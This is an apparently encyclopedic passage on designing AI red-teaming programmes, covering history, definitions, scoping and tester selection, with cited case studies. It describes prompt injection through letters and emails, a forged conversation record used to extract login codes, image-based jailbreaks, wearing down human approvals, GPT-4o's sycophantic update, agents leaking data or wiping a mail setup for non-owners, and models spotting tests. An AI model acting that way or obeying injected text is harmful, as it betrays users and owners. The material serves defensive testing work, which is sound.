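# Red teaming of AI systems: how testing programmes are designed and how companies and governments test together

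## What red teaming an AI system means

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it, with permission, to find out how it fails before malicious attackers do. The testers may be people who type messages or plant documents, or programs that generate thousands of attempts. They may look for security flaws, such as leaks of private data, or for answers that would help someone do harm. AI companies red team their models before release, and some governments test the same models under agreements with the companies. A firm that buys a model and builds a product on it also has reason to red team the product, because it can fail in ways that the model alone cannot.

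### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it instead to American simulations of the Soviet threat in the 1960s. The right date depends on whether the coloured pieces or the standing practice counts as the origin. In the Cold War games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up units and courses to teach officers to argue against their own side's plans.

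The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had independent evaluators test classified systems by acting as attackers. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job.

Chatbots became a new kind of target for red teaming. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the first large automated study, opens with that case. One language model wrote half a million questions, a DeepMind chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. When the researchers rewarded the questioning model for drawing offensive replies,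 the rate rose above 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the same word.

The first large manual study followed in the same year. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowdworkers to get Anthropic's models to say harmful things. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no such trend. ChatGPT was released that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then.

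### How it differs from other kinds of testing

Several other activities look for faults in AI systems, and people often use their names loosely. The activities differ in who carries them out, what the organisers fix in advance, and what they produce.

| Activity | Who acts | Fixed in advance | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | Anyone with the question set, usually by script | The questions and the scoring rule | A score to compare with other scores |
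| Capability evaluation | The developer or outside evaluators, who help the model do its best | The tasks, often with a level that would cause concern | An estimate of what the model can do |
| Penetration test | Authorised security testers | The machines within bounds and the rules | A list of ways past the security features |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the rules | Which flaws count and what they pay | Separate reports, with no record of what nobody tried |
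| Audit | A reviewer independent of the builders | The criteria | A judgement on whether the organisation meets them |
| Red teaming | A chosen team, with permission | The assumed attacker, the limits and what counts as failure, but not the attacks | Demonstrated failures and the steps that led to them |

A hypothetical mail-order pharmacy has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about their medicines, reads the letters that clinics email in, and can change orders. The assistant has a flaw that nobody at the pharmacy knows about. If a letter contains a sentence telling the assistant to send a patient's next parcel somewhere else, the parcel goes there.

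A benchmark will miss this flaw unless its makers had already thought of it. A capability evaluation would probably count skill at following instructions in a letter in the model's favour. Penetration testers mimic real attacks to get round security features, according to a University at Albany glossary (2019). They would check whether an outsider can reach the order database. Those checks would not catch the letter, because it is plain text that arrives by the proper route, though a good penetration tester might try it anyway. A bug bounty could turn up the flaw if an outsider happened to try it and the rules counted it. An auditor would ask to see the pharmacy's test records. A red team would start from a person who wants someone else's painkillers and work through the ways to get them, and it would reach the clinic letters fairly soon.

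The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study with 17 practitioners in China, describes red teaming, algorithm audits and content moderation as overlapping. Automation also blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. If Perez and colleagues had saved their half million questions and put them to the next model, that would have been a benchmark. Reusing questions this way is reasonable, and Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. But a saved list of attacks doesn't adapt when the defence changes, the way a real attacker would.

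### Model, system and attacker

The pharmacy's flaw lies partly in the system around the model. The model is the trained network that turns text into text, and the system is the product built around it: the filters, the tools, the order database, the clinic inbox and the people who use it. If the pharmacy made every change of address wait for the patient's confirmation, the letter would do no damage, even though the model would respond to it exactly as before. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that builders can make a secure system out of insecure parts, given the right controls, and that parts that are individually safe can combine into something unsafe.

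A review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming suggests that testers have mostly examined either the AI component or the rest of the system, but not both. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported any of the stages that normally begin a security engagement, such as agreeing the rules and scanning the target. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do at work, so the split may be narrower in practice. Even so, an attacker will target the weakest part of a system, whichever profession is responsible for it.

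A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer might word a question so that the assistant gives advice it should refuse to give.

The clinic letter is a prompt injection hidden in material that an AI system reads, with instructions that make the system act against its user. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, not the attacker, and a team that tests only through the chat window will miss the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which a user overrides the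 designer's instructions. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which means a model can treat a stranger's text as an instruction from the owner.

The letter led to a lost parcel because the AI system was an agent, meaning that it could use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, over many steps. A chatbot with no tools could have done nothing worse than produce a strange reply to the same letter.

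Red teaming requires a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route, with what skill and resources, and to whom. For the pharmacy, one entry might describe a person with no technical training who knows a patient's name, can send email, and wants controlled medicines. Without such an entry, nobody can judge whether an attack was realistic or whether the testers tried hard enough.

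### Why language models changed the task

A language model accepts anything a person can write, whereas a traditional program accepts a limited range of inputs, and its makers can usually say what it should do with each. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", and their own data show that even a very large collection of attacks can miss whole subjects. No one asked for harmful code in any of the 38,961 attacks, although the models had trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was an effective attack, and the released data contained no attacks of this kind.

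Outputs also vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can bring a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. One refusal therefore proves little. If a harmful reply comes up once in a hundred tries, a tester who tries ten times will miss it about nine times in ten. Ganguli and colleagues made use of this variation by showing each worker two replies at every turn, which gave the worker two chances to catch a harmful one.

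Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking. The dose at which a drug becomes dangerous is routine information for a nurse but could be dangerous to give to a person in despair. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and let the crowdworkers judge. Afterwards, they had three reviewers rate how well the attack had succeeded in each of 1,000 transcripts. The reviewers' agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to a yes or no. Some answers also needed an expert to judge them, and the researchers could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge whether instructions for making a drug or a bomb would work.

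In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa argue that people exaggerate how much AI differs from ordinary software, which has also always had safety risks and unpredictable faults. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software killed several patients in the 1980s because of a timing error that was hard to reproduce. They conclude that established software testing methods will work for AI with some adaptation.

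They have a good case on randomness, but the Therac-25 is weaker support on harm, since nobody needed a panel of raters to decide whether a lethal overdose was a failure. AI models and ordinary software also differ in how easily flaws can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues, who also want AI red teaming to grow out of the security tradition, observe that programmers can often fix an ordinary flaw with a small change to the code, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, though they admit that the same is true of a few security flaws.

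The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This newer difficulty has no obvious parallel in the older field.

### What the official definitions leave out

The most copied definition of AI red teaming comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the order's definition, testers often work in controlled conditions and with the system's developers. Its examples of flaws range from discriminatory outputs to the risk of misuse. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still repeats the definition's main sentence,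 and Vassilev and colleagues use a close variant.

The order described adversarial methods as what red teams use "most often", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted at the time that the order's definition did not necessarily require an attack. A company could meet the definition by going through a checklist with its own developers.

NIST's glossary entry *red team* gives an older security definition, taken from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems. It defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary against an organisation, with the aim of improving the organisation's defences by showing what an attack would do and which defences work against it. This definition leaves out harms that can occur without an attacker, such as a biased answer to an ordinary customer.

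The industry definition is broad in a different way. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes red teaming as a structured process for probing systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing for social as well as technical harms, adopts this wording. The word "capabilities" brings in most of capability evaluation, and the definition includes neither permission nor an attacker. Spring and Bawa define the term more narrowly, reserving it for "third-party" evaluation. Taken literally, that would exclude both of the 2022 studies, in which DeepMind and Anthropic tested their own models.

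Majumdar and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan, and that a team that starts work only once the model exists is too late to ask whether anyone should build it. They would have red teams at every stage, from first idea to retirement. They have a point, and the pharmacy might have done well to ask at the outset whether an assistant that reads strangers' letters should be able to alter orders. But this definition makes it hard to check whether anyone has done red teaming, because it would include almost any meeting where people question a plan.

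A narrower definition is more useful to someone who has to run or judge a testing programme. It defines red teaming as authorised, adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail in ways that matter. The ideas of authorisation and an adversary come from the security tradition, and the breadth of harm comes from the 2023 order. This definition still does not specify how skilled the attackers should be, how many attempts they get or who decides whether an attempt succeeded. The official AI definitions do not specify these points either, and Feffer and colleagues have criticised that vagueness at length.

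### The order of work

Whoever runs the programme makes those decisions, and the order matters because they depend on one another. Scope comes first, since the threat model determines what skills the testers need. They might need to be chemists, for example, or people who know a particular community. Choosing testers takes care because their ability and effort vary a great deal. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

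Next, the testers need at least as much access as the attacker they stand in for, and rules that keep their work from harming real users. Then they search for attacks that work, by hand or with automated tools, and someone counts the successes. The rule for what counts as a success has to exist before the search starts, or the testers will be making that decision while they look at their own results.

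After that, the developer fixes what it can, and the testers attack again to see whether the fixes hold. A report records what they tried and which attacks worked. The last step is to share the findings with other developers, a government testing body, or a joint research group such as the NIST consortium. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found little guidance on sharing findings. They decided largely on their own to publish their attacks, knowing that the data could also help someone train a more harmful model.

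## Deciding what to test

The pharmacy's red team will find the flaw in the clinic letters only if someone tells the testers that the inbox is part of their target. That instruction belongs in the scope, a short document that the organisation and the testers agree on before any attack begins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four things the scope should settle: the system, the surface (the places where an attacker can reach the system), the scenarios and the rules of engagement. A usable scope also records the purpose of the test and how much effort it will get.

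### Writing a scope step by step

The scope starts with the decision that the test should inform. A company might be deciding whether to release a product, whom to offer it to, or whether to let it send messages without a person's approval. Testers who are told only to "find out how safe it is" can't tell which findings are important.

The next step is to decide which harms to test for. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise starting from the possible impact and working backwards to the ways it could happen. In their experience at Microsoft, this is more likely to produce findings that matter in the real world than starting from an attack technique. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it. Using a language model to summarise patient records puts far more at risk than using the same model to help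 a novelist. A model's limits also rule out some attacks. If a small model can't read a certain encoding, an attacker can't use it to get instructions past the model's safeguards, so testing for that would probably waste time.

Testers who start from a harm can work backwards to the people who might cause it, and they need a threat model for each. Sinha and colleagues recommend making these threat models as specific as possible, basing them on evidence about real attackers, and giving priority to flaws that are both damaging and likely to be attacked. They also repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search.

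The cost of a test depends largely on the strength of the attacker it imitates. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes separate requirements for different levels of attacker, from persistent non-state groups to the best-resourced states. To imitate the strongest, a red team would need an insider's credentials, entry to the buildings and full knowledge of how the system works. Most firms can't afford that, and they should state in the scope that nobody tested against a foreign intelligence service.

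The organisation next draws the system boundary by listing the parts that testers may attack. These can include the model, the filters, the tools, the data sources, components from other suppliers, and the people who approve the system's actions. The organisation also lists anything it deliberately excludes, with the reason and the name of whoever covers the gap. Without this list of exclusions, a reader of the final report can't tell whether the testers found nothing in an area or never looked there.

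The budget covers the number of testers, how many days they work, and how they divide their time between the threat models. Finally, before the attacks start, the planners have to write down what finding would change the decision. If nobody can name a result that would delay the release, the test is not informing the decision. Where the law requires testing, it sets a minimum for all of these choices.

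### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI red team, which carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, records each failure under the same headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In their example, an assistant summarises a user's email, and a scammer sends a message with hidden instructions to display a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, the technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads, perhaps to stolen data or to malware on the user's computer. The same headings also work for an ordinary person who causes a failure by accident.

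Several of the paper's eight lessons concern what to test. One is that simple attacks often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal mathematics, and sometimes better. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 phishing pages that had probably been altered to fool an automated detector, where the attackers used tricks such as cropping and stretching logos. Another lesson is that new abilities, such as skilled persuasion, can bring harms that no benchmark measures yet. Automation helped the team test more, but specialists still had to judge answers about subjects such as medicine or weapons. The team also concluded that the work is never finished, and that a realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them.

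One of the paper's cases concerns an application that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which let an attacker reach internal resources and gain extra privileges by uploading a specially made video file. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The flaw was outside the AI model, so a team testing only the model would have missed it.

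In another case, which involved no attacker, the team tested whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes for an average user. They wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. Because a single picture of a male boss would have proved nothing, they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The paper prints four of the pictures but no counts, so readers can't tell how biased the generator was.

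All of this is one company's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their advice to start from the impact on experience, and they don't compare their operations with others that started from attack techniques. The advice is still sensible, because a team that has decided which harms to look for can at least tell whether it has tested for them.

### The model or the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues argue against testing models alone, because serious failures emerge from the way models, users and surroundings interact, and current red teaming mostly overlooks these failures. They would keep model testing, which they call the micro level, and add a macro level that covers the system from inception to retirement. During maintenance, for example, the red team might check whether false alarms have led staff to ignore real ones, and at retirement, whether private data remain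 in old backups. Findings at each level would guide work at the other.

Their paper contains no data, but others have since published relevant evidence. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of attacks on deployed agents. Testers most consistently exploited human approval, either by wearing people down with repeated requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several operations, a single input from outside led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after the agent had started. The red team states that model-level evaluation alone will not reveal these chains of events. Its post describes frequencies only in words, so readers cannot work out how often the attacks failed.

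In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, memory and computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One agent refused when someone other than its owner asked for the social security number in an email. When such a person asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over, including the number, the bank account and the medical details. A tester who asked the model only the direct question would have recorded a pass. Pasting an email into the prompt might have caught the leak when testing the model alone, but someone would have had to think of doing that. The study can't show how common such leaks are, because it was designed to establish that they happen, and the agents were early prototypes with very few restrictions.

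Some failures, however, come from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepted both pictures and text. It usually refused requests for illegal material when they were typed as text, but often complied when the instructions were written across a picture. A weakness like that could affect any product that uses the model and accepts pictures, and finding it once in the model takes less work than finding it again in every product.

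The evidence therefore supports testing the whole system as well as the model. There is much less evidence for testing across the whole life cycle. The outdated video program was a failure of maintenance, which supports the argument, but Majumdar and colleagues give no comparable example for inception or retirement. They also concede that their plan needs organisational changes and tools that don't exist yet, and that methods from computer security may not work for AI. A firm with a limited budget would do better to have its red team attack the finished product and to let the people who approve projects decide whether to build it.

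### Disputes about what to include

Security specialists look for ways to break into a system, while many AI testers look for offensive or dangerous answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how the term "red teaming" spread from the first activity to the second. Security flaws are easier to work with because testers can usually reproduce them and agree on how serious they are. Some people want separate reporting centres and reward schemes for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues oppose this because attackers ignore the distinction between AI flaws and security flaws.

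Some flaws fit both descriptions, and what an attacker could do with the system's answer matters more than the label. According to Microsoft, a chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions mostly embarrasses its maker, but an agent that does so can give an attacker the details needed for the next step of an attack.

People also disagree about whether to focus on national-security risks or everyday harms. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concentrates on national-security risks. The argument for this is that a single successful attack could kill many people. Everyday harms such as bias, breaches of privacy and damage to mental health are usually smaller, but they can reach far more people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's own test results before and after an update. The share of answers that followed the company's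 rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence, and from 77% to 91% on suicide.

*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI's baseline safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and that the company was only then adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. The two new subjects started with much lower scores than the old one. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, but this is what one would expect if developers mainly fix what they measure.

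The choice also depends on the product. The developer of a leading model has reason to test for both kinds of harm. The pharmacy has little reason to test for weapons knowledge, but it should test how its assistant responds to a customer in despair.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that testers usually picture a threat as someone trying to game or break the system. But Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious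 user". No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please and agree too much, although staff had discussed the risk. Testing the model alone could have caught this failure if sycophancy had been on the list of harms.

Agents can also do damage that nobody asked for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool, so a test that checks only its words would miss the leak. Shapira and colleagues report a case in which a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its entire email account, got the researcher's approval, and wiped its mail setup. The owner had to reinstall it, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

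It is hard to say whether that was misuse or the agent's own error. The researcher approved the reset, but the owner, whose mail it was, had no say. A scope that lists only attackers and what they want to steal would leave out the damage to the owner. Sinha and colleagues compare agents that might act against their developers' intentions to insider threats, in which the danger comes from someone who already has access.

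### How broad to go

The main argument for a narrow scope is that it concentrates the testers' effort. Thirty days spent on three attackers will show more about each than thirty days spread over twenty, so a company that claims to have tested for everything has probably tested most of it badly. A narrow scope also lets a reader check whether the testers did what they set out to do. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater".

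The case for a broad scope is that organisations don't know in advance where their systems will fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the main aim of red teaming is to see the whole "harm surface", meaning all the harms a system could cause. It repeats the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name, and that general lists of risks are too vague for a particular product. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip maker NVIDIA's framework only 10% on how it uses red-team findings, because the framework covered only risks that NVIDIA had already specified. The paper recommends open-ended red teaming, with new risk analysis whenever testers find something unexpected.

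A sensible compromise is to spend most of the budget on a few precise threat models and reserve the rest for open exploration. How much to reserve is a matter of judgement, and none of these works gives a figure. A product similar to one the team has already tested needs less exploration than the firm's first AI agent.

### A scope for an office assistant

A hypothetical accountancy firm with 300 staff wants to give each employee an assistant built on a model from an outside developer. The assistant reads the employee's incoming email, searches the folders the employee can open, writes replies and sends files. It can send files to colleagues on its own, but must get the employee's approval before sending one outside the firm. The firm sets out what to test in a one-page document.

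| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to give the assistant to all staff next month with file sending switched on |
| Harms | Clients' tax files or staff pay records reach the wrong person; the assistant deletes or alters files that the employee needs |
| Threat model 1: the outsider | Someone with no technical training who knows an employee's address and can send email. Wants a client's tax file. Hides instructions in a message or an attachment. The client suffers. |
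| Threat model 2: the colleague | An employee with an ordinary account and no right to see pay records. Wants to know what others earn. Emails requests to the assistant of someone in payroll. The staff suffer. |
| Threat model 3: the accident | A busy employee who means no harm and gives a vague instruction. The assistant sends the wrong file, or takes a drastic step that nobody wanted. The employee or a client suffers. |
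| System boundary | The assistant as staff will use it: model, instructions, filters, email and file tools, the program that opens attachments, and the approval window with the person who clicks on it |
| Exclusion 1 | Getting the assistant to explain how to make weapons. The model's developer tests for this, and the firm will read its report. |
| Exclusion 2 | Breaking into the mail server or into staff accounts with stolen passwords. The yearly penetration test covers this. |
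| Budget | Three testers for ten working days, or 30 tester-days: 12 for the outsider, 8 for the colleague, 6 for the accident and 4 for open exploration |
| Findings that would change the decision | If the outsider can repeatedly get a client file without the employee's informed approval, the firm launches with file sending switched off. If the colleague can repeatedly get pay records, or if any of 200 routine tasks ends in a misdirected or lost file, the assistant must ask before every such action. |

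The outsider gets the most time because anyone in the world can send the firm an email. In one test case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacker sent an email assistant a message forged to look like the record of an earlier conversation in which the user had asked for login codes to be forwarded. The assistant sent the attacker a real code. The firm's approval step might stop such a message, but Microsoft's experience with approvals is a good reason to have the testers attack that step too. The word "informed" is in the last row for the same reason, since an employee who clicks "yes" on a notice that misdescribes the file has not approved sending it.

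The colleague may be more dangerous than they sound. Shapira et al. found that most requests from people other than the owner succeeded. One researcher presented his request as an urgent technical problem, and the agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. The firm's assistant doesn't need approval to send files internally, so only its own judgement could stop it from sending the colleague the pay records.

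The exclusions can leave some attacks untested. An intruder with a stolen password could give the assistant orders as if he were the employee, and penetration testers might confirm that the password works without trying the assistant. The firm could add that attacker to the scope, but it would then have fewer days to test one of the others. It has kept the program that opens attachments in scope because a flaw there would resemble the one in Microsoft's video application.

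### Signs of a bad scope

A poor scope often shows in the findings. Suppose the firm's testers report 40 findings, of which 35 are rude or biased replies in the chat window and none involves a file. A rude reply takes a minute to provoke, while an attack through the inbox may take a morning to set up, so testers under pressure to produce results will favour the chat window. The long list would look impressive but wouldn't help the firm make its decision. The remedy is to record every attempt under each threat model, including the failures, so that the firm can see whether the testers tried the harder attacks and failed or never tried them.

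A successful attack is also a bad sign if it needs more access than the threat model allows, or produces only what the attacker could have found with a web search. Either result may interest researchers, but it is weak evidence of what the attacker described in the scope could do. If the most serious findings all come from the days set aside for open exploration, the firm probably chose the wrong threat models and should rewrite them before the next round.

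Testers sometimes notice problems that fall outside the scope of the tests. Before the April 2025 release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model because its measurements generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. It later called that the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

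## Choosing the testers and briefing them

A red team's findings depend on who its members are and what the organiser asks them to do. A different group of testers, for example, might have noticed nothing odd about GPT-4o.

### What each kind of tester finds and misses

An organisation can use its own staff as testers, bring in outsiders or do both. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, advise considering timing, subject knowledge and trade secrets when choosing. Employees can help early by working out where outsiders should concentrate, and can test things that outsiders can't see for legal reasons. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company lacks, and readers have more reason to trust their results. Ahmad and colleagues say external testing takes a lot of time and money but don't give prices, so the costs in this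 table are rough comparisons.

| Testers | Good at finding | Cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Flaws in unreleased or confidential parts of the system | Salaries all year round | Attacks that their colleagues haven't thought of either |
| Contracted security firm | Ways through the software, tools and approvals around the model | High daily fees, and time to agree a contract | Harmful answers that look normal to a non-specialist |
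| Subject experts | Wrong or dangerous answers in their own field | High fees, and few people to choose from | Technical attacks, and the habits of ordinary users |
| Crowdworkers | Common failures across many topics | Little per attempt, but a lot of time to review the results | Anything that takes expertise or long preparation |
| Regional and language specialists | Slang, rumours and insults that outsiders don't recognise | Separate recruitment for each place or language | Failures outside the places and languages they know |

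Ren and colleagues' interviews with practitioners in China support several of these entries. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws in the training, where those colleagues have put their defences. An engineer on a therapy app had brought in psychologists, who knew their subject but not how people behave with a chatbot. Their standard questionnaires often confused or annoyed people when an AI sent them. One company recruited aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. Open competitions go further by letting anyone take part.

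### How OpenAI picks and equips its testers

OpenAI has used outside testers for its leading models since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Its staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results. The company uses the threat models for those areas to decide whom to recruit. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading pictures and bias mattered more. Testers can narrow or widen the areas as they learn more.

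The staff also decide which version of the model the testers get. Testing a version without safeguards shows early what the model can do, but that version is harder to use, and the findings may no longer apply once safeguards are added. Later versions have some or most of the safeguards. Only the released product, which the public is already using, has all of them, including the monitoring that catches abusive accounts.

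The interface affects what testers try. With API access, they can run many attempts automatically, while the ordinary product encourages them to behave like customers. A purpose-built feedback page can show them several answers side by side.

OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model, its known limits, its safeguards and the risks that matter most. When the aim is to discover new risks, testers often get open-ended instructions. In more structured tests, they get fixed subjects and threat models. In both cases they usually record each prompt and reply, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why.

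According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Other testers found "visual synonyms" that got sexual images past DALL-E's filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. The paper doesn't compare one mix of testers with another or report what the testers missed, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI works than of whether its choices are right.

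### Microsoft's outside network

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from cybersecurity experts. In July 2026 the company announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a network meant to supply knowledge the team lacks. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the most serious failures involve specialist subjects, languages or regions that no in-house team can cover fully.

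Under EXTRA, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents. Some study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Separately, the company is recruiting researchers, practitioners and regional experts for its red teaming. Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that amount, the total was $450,000, which would not pay for many researchers.

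The gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research towards its products. That protects the labs' independence, but it also means a lab can belong to EXTRA without testing anything Microsoft makes. The announcement includes no test findings, so membership of EXTRA is not yet evidence that outsiders have tested a particular product. The announcement also omits what the specialists will earn, which products they will test and whether they may publish.

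### How wording changes the results

OpenAI gives some testers open instructions and others detailed ones. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found 13 ways in which instructions and the arrangements around them differ. These include length, how narrowly the instructions name a risk, whether they give examples or define harm, what they forbid, and how much time testers get. Anthropic told its 2022 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers supplied a taxonomy of harms with criteria for each. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

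To measure the effect of wording, the researchers took instructions from five exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan, and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

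An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each set and improved them with an existing automated method. The researchers sent the prompts to five openly available models, making 22,500 attacks in all. A different AI model scored the replies out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Some replies were unusable, which left 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
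|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied widely between harms, which the overall figures don't show. For physical harm and autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became narrower, but for psychological harm the narrowest instructions worked best, with a 22.7% success rate. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, compared with about 5% when they named loss of life or ricin. A team that looks only for the best-known danger might therefore report that a model is safer than it is.

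Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

The evidence on detail is stronger than the evidence on examples and definitions, because the researchers set the level of detail themselves, along with the kind of harm. They didn't set the length, the examples or the definitions. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, and the researchers acknowledge that some other difference between those texts could explain the results. The evidence on detail is also limited. Each narrow version named just one specific harm, so the result for physical harm may have more to do with ricin than with detail. The statistical model, including the choice of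 target, explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded.

A success rate also doesn't measure how many different problems the attacks exposed. Examples could raise the rate just by leading the attacker to repeat one trick that works.

The study's main limitation is that no human testers took part. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have lowered success by triggering refusals. If it was the attacking model that refused, the finding is weak evidence about people, who need to know what counts as a failure. The researchers don't claim that simulations can replace studies of human testers. They still give sound advice, which is to publish the instructions with the results, or to describe them under the 13 headings if the full text could help someone do harm.

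### When the firm doesn't want bad news

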